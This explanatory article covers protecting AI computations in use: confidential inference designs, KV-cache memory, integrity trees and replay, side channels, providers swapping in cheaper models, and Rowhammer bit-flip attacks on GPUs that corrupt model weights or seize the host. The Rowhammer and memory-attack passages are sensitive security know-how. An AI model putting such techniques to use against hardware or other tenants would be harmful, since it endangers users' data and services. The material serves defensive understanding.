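# Protecting the computation of AI systems, as distinct from their data in transit and at rest

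## What does it mean to secure a computation?

Securing a computation means keeping others from reading data while a processor works on it, and making sure that the result is the one the program should give. An AI system's computation is mostly arithmetic on a very large scale. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists of learned numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with numbers that represent the user's text. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Training is the process of computing the weights, and inference is running the finished model on an input.

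AI computations usually run in a data centre, often on machines that belong to neither the model's owner nor its user. Engineers can protect them with processors that isolate part of a machine from its operator, encryption that allows calculation on data while it stays encrypted, or mathematical proofs that a result is correct. They can also repeat some of the work elsewhere to check it. These methods differ greatly in cost and in what they leave exposed.

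### States of data and properties of a computation

Security engineers describe data as in transit when it is crossing a network, at rest when it is in storage, and in use when a processor is working on it (Confidential Computing Consortium, *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing*, 2022). Encryption protects data well in transit and at rest. But data in the cloud is usually decrypted for processing, according to *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, says an intruder could then change the data as well as read it.

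Securing a computation means protecting its integrity as well as its confidentiality, or secrecy. Integrity means that the output is what the stated program produces from the stated model and input. This requires that nobody tampers with the data or the code (the Confidential Computing Consortium lists the two separately) and that the hardware calculates correctly. Integrity matters even when nothing is secret, because someone who asks a public model a public question still needs the model's real answer. A machine could also keep a prompt completely secret and still run the wrong program on it.

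Freshness, which is easier to overlook, means that a value read from memory is the latest one written. Suppose a memory chip holds encrypted values, each with a tag that exposes tampering. An attacker copies a value and its tag, waits until the processor has written a newer value, and puts the old pair back. The old pair is genuine, so the check passes and the processor uses stale data. The same attack works on whole files. An operator could load last year's signed weights, with a flaw that the owner has since repaired. The Consortium counts such replay and rollback attacks among the "grey areas" that some chip vendors cover and others don't.

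Availability, meaning that the service answers at all, is mostly outside this subject. Whoever controls a machine can switch it off, and the Consortium does not require protected hardware to withstand such attacks. This exclusion matters less than it might seem, because users notice when an answer is missing but may never notice when one is wrong.

### One request through a language model

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches a research design, not a running product, for a service that decrypts requests as little as possible. The prompt leaves the user's side encrypted. The API server, which receives requests, decrypts the prompt, splits it into tokens (short pieces of text, each with its own number), encrypts the result and passes it on. The inference server then keeps the request encrypted until it reaches a small program called the loader. The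 loader decrypts the request and sends it to an accelerator, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many multiplications at once.

The model's weights are encrypted in storage, and the loader decrypts them once a key server releases the key. The server releases it only after attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a simpler variant in which the service provider decrypts the prompt on arrival and forwards it, so the provider can read whatever the user wrote. In either set-up, the prompt is eventually decrypted, because code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory for the GPU to process them, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of the protected mode of NVIDIA's GPUs.

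The GPU turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through the model's layers, multiplying them by one matrix of weights after another. In the part of each layer called attention, it computes a query, a key and a value for every token, then compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much of each earlier token's value to mix in. The GPU first processes the whole prompt together in a phase called prefill, which produces the first token of the reply. It then generates the rest in a phase called decode, producing one token per pass through the model.

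Recomputing the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every pass would be wasteful, so the GPU keeps them in its memory, in what engineers call the KV cache. With the cache, as *SLIM* (2026) explains, attention for a new token shrinks from a product of two matrices to a product of a matrix and a single vector. The price is memory. *Stream2LLM* (2026) gives the size of the cache as

$$M_{KV} = 2\,L\,\ell\,d\,\frac{h_{kv}}{h}\,b$$

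where $L$ is the number of layers, $\ell$ the number of tokens, $d$ the width of the model, $h_{kv}/h$ the ratio of key-value heads to attention heads (several attention heads can share one set of keys and values), and $b$ the bytes per number. The 2 counts keys and values. Take a model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192, one key-value head for every eight attention heads and two bytes per number. Each token then costs about 330 kilobytes, and a conversation of 100,000 tokens about 33 gigabytes.

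Two consequences matter for security. First, every decode step rereads the weights and the cache but does relatively little arithmetic, so decode spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory (*Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage*, 2026). A reply of 500 tokens takes one prefill and 499 decode steps, so a single corrupted weight can do damage hundreds of times. Second, the cache can outlive the request. Serving systems reuse it for other requests that begin with the same text, which cuts the cost per token by up to about 90%, according to *Tutti* (2026). Operators therefore have a strong reason to keep data derived directly from what users typed.

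At the end of each pass, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, a step called sampling. Anyone who wants to check the answer later therefore needs the random numbers as part of the stated input, and even then small rounding differences between runs complicate the check. In Anthropic's sketch, encryption resumes when the finished reply leaves the loader on its way to the user.

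### One training step

Training repeats a shorter cycle a great many times. The machine reads a batch of examples from storage, decrypts it and runs it through the model as in prefill. It compares the model's predictions with the text that really came next and computes a loss, a single number for how wrong the predictions were. Working backwards through the layers, it then finds the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew a little. The update moves each weight slightly the other way:

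$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(w_t; B_t)$$

$w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Most optimisers also keep running averages of past gradients. In a large run, many GPUs work on different parts of the batch and combine their gradients over a network before updating the weights. The system periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimiser's averages, so that training can resume after a crash.

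Ordinarily, a training batch is decrypted when it leaves storage, and encryption resumes only when the checkpoint is saved. In between, the examples, weights and gradients are all unencrypted in GPU memory, and traffic between the GPUs needs its own protection. A wrong multiplication during inference spoils one reply, but during training it alters the next weights, $w_{t+1}$, and every later step starts from them. No one can know the correct final weights without doing the training.

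### How a machine stores a weight

A weight is a floating-point number, the binary cousin of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, a group of bits called the exponent gives the power of two, and the remaining bits, the mantissa, give the significant digits. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the exponent has eight bits and the mantissa seven. With $s$, $e$ and $m$ for the three fields read as whole numbers, an ordinary value is

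$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{128}\right)$$

The weight 0.15625, for instance, has $s=0$, $e=124$ and $m=32$. Flipping the last bit of the mantissa changes the weight to about 0.1572, which would rarely have a noticeable effect on a model's output, while flipping the top bit of the exponent changes it to about $5 \times 10^{37}$. The harm a memory error does therefore depends heavily on which bit it changes.

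Providers also deliberately quantise weights, rounding them to eight bits or fewer, which saves memory and money but slightly alters the model's behaviour.

### Who distrusts whom

A threat model states who the attackers are and what they can do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic start from three parties (the model's owner, the user, and the service provider that runs the hardware), each of which treats the other two as attackers. The owner fears theft of the weights. The user wants neither the owner nor the provider to read the prompt or the reply. The provider wants to be able to show that it can't read this data, but without special measures it can. Cohere, an AI company, sells a protected service, and its *Security Model* says that the supplier of a conventional machine can read anything in the machine's memory.

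Another tenant, who rents part of the same machine, has far less power. This tenant has no right to read other tenants' memory but shares hardware with them, and may learn something from timing or corrupt their data. An outside auditor, such as a regulator, has to distrust both the owner and the provider, because both may want a favourable finding. The owner may not want to give the auditor the weights.

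How much each party must trust without checking depends on the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. Bartock and colleagues distinguish a trusted element, which something else relies on, from a trustworthy one, which deserves that reliance, so being in the base doesn't show that a component is trustworthy. On an ordinary cloud server, the user relies on the processor, its firmware, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several tenants), the model-serving program and the provider's administrators. Protected hardware is designed to remove the need to trust the hypervisor and the administrators, but the remaining list can still be long. In the NVIDIA system that Gu and colleagues examined, it includes the whole virtual machine that controls the GPU, so an attacker who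 takes over that virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, warns that ensuring the integrity of the entire base takes deep expertise.

### The cheaper model and the honest fault

The provider has its own motive to alter the computation, because it can save money by doing so. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies providers that advertise one model and serve another, perhaps a smaller one or a quantised copy. It frames the audit as a statistical test, where $P_{spec}(y|x)$ is the probability that the advertised model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P_{actual}(y|x)$ is the probability that the service does. The provider is honest if the two agree for every prompt that users are likely to send.

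It is hard to tell from the output text alone whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their quantised copies, and accuracy stayed close to 50%, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98% of the time. A provider can make a swap even harder to detect by swapping models on only some requests, or by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the real model.

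Cruder substitution can be detected. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints (a model as sold by a particular reseller) at three of these services, and 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it, that the other 14 services might behave better or worse, and that the data do not show intent.

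Integrity can fail without any intent to deceive. Cai and colleagues mention providers who reroute requests to a different model variant when the right one is overloaded. A worn or defective chip can get a multiplication wrong without raising an error. Either way, the user gets a wrong answer, so a check on integrity should catch accidents as well as fraud.

Part of the remedy is for the owner to commit to a specific model. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and in practice nobody can find two files with the same result. An owner who publishes the hash of the weights therefore cannot later claim that different weights were the ones committed to. If the data is short or guessable, an outsider could hash every candidate and compare, so the owner mixes in a secret random value $r$, publishes $c = H(r \,\|\, \text{data})$, and reveals $r$ and the data only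 when someone has to check. The owner can hash a large file in blocks, then hash the hashes in pairs until one value remains. Confirming any one block in a file of a million blocks then takes only about 20 extra hashes. A commitment fixes the file but does not show that the GPU used it for a given answer, which is much harder to establish.

### What falls outside

A model can behave badly even when the processor executes it faithfully. Someone may have poisoned the training data, the training objective may have rewarded the wrong behaviour, or the model may follow instructions hidden in a web page it reads (prompt injection). In all of these cases, the processor can run exactly the stated program on exactly the stated weights and input, and every check on the computation will pass, even if the weights contain a hidden backdoor. These problems require other methods, such as screening data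 and testing the model's behaviour.

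## Why is a computation harder to protect than data sent or stored?

Someone who sends a message or stores a file can protect it with authenticated encryption, which hides the data and exposes any change to it. In AES-GCM, a common kind on the web, the sender scrambles the data with a secret key and uses the same key to compute a 16-byte tag from the result. The receiver, who also holds the key, recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. An attacker without the key has to guess, and a random guess at a tag is right about once in $2^{128}$, or $3 \times 10^{38}$, attempts. The tag stays at 16 bytes whether the message is a line of text or several gigabytes. (The attacker's odds do improve slightly as messages grow, so software splits very large files into pieces with a tag each.)

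This guarantee depends on the key staying secret and on the assumption that AES output looks random to anyone without the key. Cryptographers have publicly tried to refute that assumption for more than two decades without finding a practical break. The guarantee does not depend on the machines that carry the message. Even if every router along the way is hostile, the worst they can do is record the message's size and timing or fail to deliver it.

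No tool protects a program while it runs on someone else's machine with as little overhead as encrypting stored or sent data. There are several reasons, some of which engineers can work around more easily than others.

### Processors need plaintext

A processor can't ordinarily do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. AES is designed to hide any relation between its input and output, so multiplying the encrypted forms of 3 and 5 gives a meaningless result instead of the encrypted form of 15. Homomorphic encryption preserves such relations but requires far more computation.

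Servers with encrypted memory decrypt data at the edge of the processor. In Intel's design, the encryption engine sits on the path to the external memory buses, and everything inside the chip, including its caches, stays in plaintext (Intel, 2026). This encryption protects data on the wires and in the memory modules, but inside the chip, only access rules keep one program from reading another's data.

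### Nobody has the right answer in advance

A tag works because the correct message exists before anyone sends it. The receiver only has to establish that the data is unchanged. A computation is supposed to change its data, so "unchanged" is no test. With $w$ for the weights, $x$ for the prompt and any random numbers, and $f$ for the program, the claim to check is

$$y = f(w, x)$$

and the user doesn't know $y$ until the provider supplies it.

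The provider normally encrypts and tags its reply. The tag shows that the reply came from the provider's machine and that nobody altered it on the way, but it would be just as valid if the wrong model had produced the reply.

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the same gap in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He wrote that a service that processes a customer's data "may not perform as advertised", and he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program. He noted that a cheated customer at least has the incorrect outputs as evidence. This evidence is less useful with a language model, because the customer may be unable to recognise it, as with the quantised copies that Cai and colleagues tested.

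### The cost of checking

The obvious way to check a computation is to repeat it. Take a model with 70 billion weights. To produce one token, the GPU multiplies each weight by some number and adds the product to a running sum, so it performs about

$$2 \times 7 \times 10^{10} = 1.4 \times 10^{11}$$

operations, and a little more for attention. A reply of 500 tokens takes about $7 \times 10^{13}$. A user who repeats the work has to do all of it again, on hardware with room for 140 gigabytes of weights (at two bytes each), and can do so only if the owner hands the weights over. Checking the tag on the same reply, which is some 2,000 characters long, takes a few thousand processor instructions. The difference is a factor of roughly ten billion.

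Because the checker already has the whole reply, it can run all 500 tokens through the model together, as in prefill. This uses the hardware much more efficiently than generating them one at a time, but requires the same number of multiplications.

Many other computations take far less work to check than to do. Finding the prime factors of a large number may take a supercomputer months, but anyone can confirm the result with a single multiplication. The text of a model's reply contains nothing that allows a similar check of the computation that produced it. Some of that computation consists of multiplying matrices, and a randomised test can check the product of two matrices with much less computation than multiplying them takes. However, the test needs the intermediate matrices, which an ordinary reply doesn't include.

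The problem is worse for training, which by the usual rule of thumb takes about six operations per weight for each token of training data. For the same model and 15 trillion tokens, that is about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. To repeat them, an auditor would need a data centre comparable to the developer's.

### Keeping track of memory that changes

Replay is easy to stop on a network connection. Messages arrive in order, so both ends count them and use the count to compute each message's authentication tag. A replayed message fails the check because its tag was computed with an earlier count. One eight-byte counter in each direction is enough for the whole connection.

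Memory has no such order, because the processor reads and writes blocks of 64 bytes, called cache lines, in whatever sequence the program requires. Each line therefore has its own history of writes. In a model with the dimensions used earlier to size the KV cache, the keys and values for each new token fill more than 5,000 lines. The GPU also writes intermediate results, which it overwrites almost at once. During training, the weights change at every step too.

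Intel's first attempt at this problem was thorough. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolate part of a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, described the hardware that protects SGX's memory on the assumption that only the inside of the processor package is safe. Dong, Rosenblum and Narayanasamy (2024), in *Toleo*, explain how the scheme works. Each line has a version number $v$ that increases with every write, and the engine computes the line's tag as

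$$\text{tag} = H_k(v, a, c)$$

where $H_k$ is a hash function with a secret key, $a$ the address and $c$ the encrypted line. If an attacker puts back an old line with its old tag, the check fails because $v$ has moved on.

But there are too many version numbers to fit on the chip, so they have to be stored in the same exposed memory, where the attacker can put back an old version number together with the old line. The engine therefore protects the version numbers with further version numbers, each covering a group of eight, and repeats this level by level. This forms a tree whose top is small enough to keep inside the processor, out of the attacker's reach.

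The tree takes up space and time. SGX's version numbers are 56 bits long, which means seven bytes for every 64 bytes of data. A rack of servers with 28 terabytes of memory would need about three terabytes for the version numbers alone. As for time, a tree with eight branches at each node, over $M$ bytes of memory, has about

$$\log_8 \frac{M}{64}$$

levels. That makes 7 levels for 128 megabytes and 13 for 28 terabytes, and Dong and colleagues give the same figures for the extra memory accesses that a single read or write can cause.

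The increase from 7 to 13, though small next to the roughly 200,000-fold growth in memory, slows a language model during decode because every extra access uses the same memory bandwidth as the program, and fetching numbers from memory already limits the model's speed. The processor can keep recently used version numbers in a cache on the chip, but Dong and colleagues cite measurements in which 32 kilobytes of cache per core held the needed number only 60–70% of the time, and the rate drops as the tree grows.

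The worst case overstates the overhead for some programs. Decode reads the weights in order, and eight neighbouring lines share a node. If the chip keeps each node until it is no longer needed, a full sweep fetches $1/8 + 1/64 + \dots = 1/7$ as many nodes as lines, which adds about 14% to traffic. Programs that jump around in memory, such as databases, don't get this reduction.

A designer could also keep the tree shallow and store a wider top level on the chip. But *Scaling Intel SGX*, an undated set of slides on Intel's later design, notes that this storage grows in proportion to the protected memory.

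### Why servers went without freshness

The original SGX protected only 128 megabytes of memory. Programs that needed more had to swap pages in and out of the protected area, which slowed some of them fivefold, according to Dong and colleagues. This limit was tolerable for guarding a password or a key, but it ruled out running a language model.

Intel dropped the tree from its later server chips because, according to an Intel support page, it took up space on the chip and was hard to expand. Without the tree, the limit on protected memory rose from 256 megabytes to 512 gigabytes per processor. These chips instead use a form of encryption called AES-XTS, which has no version numbers or tags.

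Most full-disk encryption uses AES-XTS too, and it usually has no tags either. Memory is the weaker case because the attacker can see more. A thief who steals a switched-off laptop gets one snapshot of the disk, but someone who fits an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and its memory, can watch the same addresses change for weeks. Under AES-XTS, the same 16 bytes at the same address with the same key always produce the same encrypted 16 bytes. The attacker can therefore compile a dictionary of which encrypted value stands for which plaintext, and Intel notes that each 64-byte line yields four of these dictionaries. Software can prevent this by mixing fresh random data into every write, which takes extra storage. Mixing in random data only once makes the dictionary larger but doesn't prevent the attack.

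Intel now offers two integrity modes for its protected virtual machines. Logical integrity relies on encryption and access rules, and cryptographic integrity adds a tag to each line of memory. The table compares the protection Intel claims these modes provide against a physical attacker with what *Scaling Intel SGX* lists for the original SGX design.

| A physical attacker tries to | Original SGX | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
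|---|---|---|---|
| read memory | protected | partly protected | partly protected |
| change memory | protected | not protected | partly protected |
| put back old contents | protected | not protected | not protected |

The added tag is much shorter than the 16 bytes of AES-GCM. Intel gives its length as 28 bits in one place and 29 in another, so a random guess succeeds about once in several hundred million attempts. An attacker can't quietly keep guessing, because a failed check makes the hardware return a fixed pattern and mark the line as poisoned. The tag is short because it has to fit in the spare bits that servers reserve for error-correcting code, which repairs accidental bit flips. Storing it there uses no extra memory or bandwidth, but it leaves less room for error correction, so an operator who turns on this protection against deliberate changes gets a less reliable machine.

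Both modes do stop replay by software, including the hypervisor. Intel chose to protect large memories against software attacks by a malicious administrator and to accept more risk from physical ones. AMD made a similar choice for its protected virtual machines. After researchers read encrypted data from the memory bus, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) classed physical attacks as out of scope and announced no fix. Whether excluding physical attacks is reasonable depends on who has access to the building. For a user who distrusts the provider itself, the exclusion leaves out an important attacker. In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues later exploited the lack of freshness protection on both companies' processors.

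GPUs avoid the tree in a different way. Their fast memory sits in the same package as the processor, and the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for NVIDIA's protected mode excludes attackers who open the package to probe it, because doing so would probably destroy the chip.

*Toleo* applies the same idea to servers. Dong and colleagues propose to keep only the version numbers in a sealed memory device with its own trusted logic. The processor can rely on what the device returns, so it does not need the tree. Programs also tend to write neighbouring lines equally often (weights that an operator loads once and never changes are an extreme case), so the device can store the version numbers for a 4-kilobyte page in as little as 12 bytes, compared with 448 in the original format. They estimate that one 168-gigabyte device could cover 28 terabytes and slow programs by about 2%. The design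 adds another component that must be trusted, and it assumes that neither the device nor the processor leaks information through side channels.

*SecScale* (2024) is designed for ordinary hardware instead and lets the processor use data before the check on it has finished. According to the paper, no proposal from the previous three years had protected large memories against replay on generic hardware with only a modest slowdown. Replay protection for terabytes of memory therefore looks difficult but solvable. Still, Intel's paper of April 2026 lists no protection against physical replay in either mode.

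### Running programs leak

Unlike a stored file, a running program takes time, uses memory and slows down other programs on the same machine, and all of these effects can carry information. Lampson's 1973 note is the classic statement of the difficulty. He imagined a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that someone else wrote and may want to keep secret. The confinement problem is how to let the service work on the data without letting it pass any to the service's owner. A user who sends a prompt to a company's model is in much the same position as Lampson's customer.

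The operating system can block the obvious routes, such as files and messages, although Lampson warned that even finding them all is hard. The service could also encode a few bits in the amount of its bill. Or it could alternate between calculating and reading from disk in a pattern that an accomplice on the same machine would notice as changes in speed. Lampson called routes like this last one covert channels, because nobody intended them to carry information. Noise doesn't close them, because with suitable coding a program can send data through any channel it affects even slightly, though perhaps very slowly.

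Lampson proposed letting the customer decide in advance how the program will look from outside, and having the operating system enforce this by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. He conceded that this might be very inefficient and suggested limiting the leak as a less demanding alternative. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to slow systems down unreasonably, according to course slides from Purdue University. Language models today have the same problem, because the time a model spends on decode reveals roughly how long its reply is. To hide the length completely, the service would have to make every user wait as long as the longest reply takes.

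Code can also leak information unintentionally, through side channels. For instance, when a serving system reuses the KV cache from another user's request, prefill finishes sooner, and the second user can infer from the quick response that someone else recently submitted the same opening text. Memory encryption doesn't prevent such leaks. Gueron (2016) stressed in a talk on the original SGX engine that even this design, with its full integrity tree, did not hide when the processor wrote data or to which address.

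Protective measures can even make a leak worse. Intel changed the mechanism that keeps its processors' caches consistent, so that untrusted software could not use it to attack protected memory. Intel acknowledges that the change lets an attacker observe a program's memory accesses more precisely, down to a single cache line. The usual defence is to write programs whose memory accesses do not depend on secret data, which takes care and often makes the programs slower.

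### A long and partly secret list of things to trust

AES is a published standard that fits in a few hundred lines of code. The trusted computing base of a protected GPU is larger and much harder to inspect. When Gu and colleagues studied NVIDIA's protected mode, they found that the company had left the roles of its security processors largely undocumented. They had to work out these roles by intercepting exchanges between NVIDIA's software and the chip and comparing them with the company's patents, which are deliberately worded broadly.

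Some basic facts stayed unclear, such as which of the GPU's internal processors switches on the protected mode and signs the attestation. A talk at NVIDIA's GTC conference and the patents differed on this. Gu and colleagues considered the discrepancy harmless, since the user has to trust both processors anyway, but it shows how little an outsider can confirm. Secrecy means users have to accept much of the design on NVIDIA's word. It doesn't make the design weak, but a serious flaw in any of several components could undo the protection.

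### Is the comparison fair?

One could object that encryption looks strong only because the comparison leaves out its weaknesses. Data sent over an encrypted channel is also in plaintext at both ends, and real systems often fail there or through careless handling of keys. Heartbleed, a bug found in the widely used OpenSSL library in 2014, let attackers read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including its private keys, without breaking the cipher.

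Systems that encrypt their traffic can still fail at the ends of the channel. Those ends are computers, and a server that leaks its keys from memory has failed to protect data in use, so these failures support the claim that computation is harder to protect. Encrypting a channel removes the need to trust anyone between its two ends. When two people exchange messages, both ends belong to someone who wants the contents kept secret, but when a user queries a hosted model, one end belongs to the provider, who may be the party the user distrusts.

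Cryptographic methods for protecting computations already exist. With homomorphic encryption, a server can process a prompt without ever decrypting it. With a succinct proof, the provider attaches a short certificate that $y = f(w, x)$. Checking such a proof typically takes much less computation than repeating the original work, and under standard cryptographic assumptions the chance of forging one is negligible (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). These methods give a computation the same kind of guarantee that AES-GCM gives a message, and users don't have to trust the provider's hardware for the property each method protects.

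However, neither method does everything that authenticated encryption does. A server using homomorphic encryption could run a different program on the encrypted prompt and return a properly encrypted wrong answer, unless it also proves that it ran the right program. A provider who produces a succinct proof ordinarily sees the prompt. Both methods also multiply the work of the computation itself, whereas encrypting a message adds only a little work per byte. For large models, that multiple is still far too high for everyday use.

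Protecting a computation therefore takes more computing or more trust than protecting data sent or stored, and usually some of both. Memory encryption without an integrity tree adds little overhead, but the user has to trust the chip's maker and everyone who can open the server. Repeating the work on one's own machine removes the need to trust the provider, but takes about as much computing as the original. Theory does not rule out protecting a computation as firmly as a message, but nobody can yet do it for a large model with comparable overhead.

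## Can an attacker change a model by flipping bits in its memory?

On some graphics cards, an attacker who can run an ordinary program can flip bits in memory that belongs to someone else, and one flip in the right place can ruin a model. This technique, known as Rowhammer, exploits a weakness in the memory chips, so the access rules that normally keep one program away from another's data don't stop it. It matters for attackers who don't control the machine, such as another tenant on the same card or the author of an untrusted program that runs there. A dishonest provider doesn't need Rowhammer, because whoever runs the machine can load different weights.

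### How reading one row disturbs the next

A memory chip holds each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the hardware regularly refreshes every cell by reading it and writing it back. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) measured a refresh about every 23 milliseconds on the NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory.

Cells sit in rows of one or two kilobytes, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any part of it. Each opening makes cells in neighbouring rows lose charge slightly faster. Normally the next refresh comes long before this has any effect. But an attacker's program, reading only memory it is allowed to read, can make the chip open the same row many thousands of times between two refreshes. A weak cell nearby can then lose enough charge to read as the opposite bit, and the refresh writes the wrong value back.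 On the A6000 this took at least 12,300 openings.

Memory makers counter this attack with target row refresh, in which the chip keeps a short list of frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbours early. On the A6000, the list seems to hold 16 rows for each bank, a section of the chip with its own set of rows. An attacker can fill the list with decoy rows to keep the row that causes the bit flips off it. Researchers had used this trick against ordinary computer memory for years before anyone made it work on a separate graphics card, where memory responds more slowly and its layout is secret.

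### Why a single bit can matter

FP16, another common 16-bit format, differs from bfloat16 in having five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. An ordinary value is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\right)$$

The closest FP16 number to 0.01 has $e = 8$ and $m = 287$. In binary, $e$ is 01000. If the top exponent bit flips, it becomes 11000, or 24, and the weight changes as follows:

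$$2^{-7} \times 1.2803 \approx 0.01 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 2^{9} \times 1.2803 \approx 655$$

Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. Nearly all weights in a trained model are smaller than 1 in size, and every such weight has a 0 in that position, so flipping the bit always increases its size.

One oversized weight can dominate the sum it contributes to. Suppose a model adds up 4,096 products, each of an input of size about 1 and a weight of size about 0.01, with random signs. The products largely cancel, so the sum is typically around 0.6 in size. If one of the weights is the corrupted one, the sum is instead around 655 or −655, and that value passes to the following layers. A flip in the mantissa, by contrast, can change an ordinary weight by at most half its value.

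Weights stored as eight-bit integers are less fragile, because flipping the top bit moves a weight by only half of its range. However, quantised models usually also store floating-point scale factors, each applied to a group of weights, and flipping an exponent bit in one of these would corrupt the whole group.

### From eight flips to control of the machine

*GPUHammer* was the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. Lin and colleagues hammered four memory banks of an A6000 for about 30 hours each, with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off, and found eight bit flips. Their attack on a model assumed that two tenants took turns using the card. It also relied on a widely used memory manager that immediately reassigns freed memory to the next program that requests it, which let the attacker place the victim's weights on a cell prone to flipping.

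One attack flipped bits in five image-recognition models with FP16 weights. When the flip hit the top exponent bit, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to between 0.02% and 0.08%, depending on which memory cell flipped. The test has 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score 0.1%. Two other flips landed in the mantissa and lowered every model's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The large drops are the worst of 50 tries per model, each with the weights in a different place in memory, but on average eight tries were enough to destroy nearly all of a model's accuracy. With 32-bit weights the attack did little damage, because none of the flips lined up with the top exponent bit.

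In 2026 three further attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, targeted page tables instead of weights. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. If a bit flip changes an entry, the program can reach memory it should not have access to. If the altered entry points to another page table, the attacker can edit that table to gain access to all the memory on the card. The attacker can then read and change prompts and weights wherever they are stored, not just in cells that are prone to flipping.

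TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* describes attacks by three independent teams, all of which reached the host computer's memory from its GPU. GDDRHammer and GeForge worked only with the host's IOMMU off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. GPUBreach took over the host even with the IOMMU on. It also severely reduced a model's accuracy by altering library code in GPU memory, which a check on the weights alone would miss.

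*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains why these attacks produced so few flips. All of them opened the decoy rows about as often as the damaging rows, which wasted much of the time between refreshes. Repeating the requests for the damaging rows more often didn't help by itself, because the GPU merges similar memory requests into one. GPUThor avoids the merging and takes advantage of target row refresh acting far less often on these cards than earlier attackers had assumed. It opens the damaging rows 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did.

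| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000, ECC off | What the attackers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | ruined image models |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | control of the host, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | control of the host, even with ECC on |

Three related cards, the RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000, produced about 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. On the A6000 with ECC off, an attacker needed 21.9 hours to take over the host with GPUHammer's access pattern and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's, including the search for a usable flip.

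### How error correction fails

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised GPU owners to switch on ECC, and AMD also pointed to ECC on its GDDR6 cards in its *GPUHammer* notice. The advice was sound for the attacks known before GPUThor, because ECC stopped them.

ECC stores extra bits computed from the data. When the hardware reads the data, it recomputes these bits, and if one bit has flipped, the pattern of mismatches shows which one. Two flips in the same block produce a pattern that matches no single flip, so the hardware detects the error but can't correct it. Three flips can produce the same pattern as a single flip of a different bit. The hardware then flips that correct bit, leaving four wrong bits instead of three, and reports a successful correction.

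NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code, but Lin and colleagues infer that it protects each block of 16 bytes separately. With ECC off, they found 387 cases of two flips in the same block and two cases of three flips across the four cards. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips. These figures indicate what errors ECC would have faced. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) presents them as showing that ECC failed on all four cards, which they don't show.

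The researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000, which they owned, because the cloud provider that rented them the other cards didn't allow it. In four of the A6000's memory banks, about 1% of its memory, they recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it silently corrected to a wrong value. If the rest of the memory is similar, the card may have dozens of places where such a silent error can occur, though a single case is weak evidence for any estimate.

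The detected errors occurred about once an hour, and each one stopped every program on the card until someone reset the card. An attacker could cause these errors just to keep a service down. Lin and colleagues estimate that a cloud machine attacked this way would lose nearly 23% of its working time.

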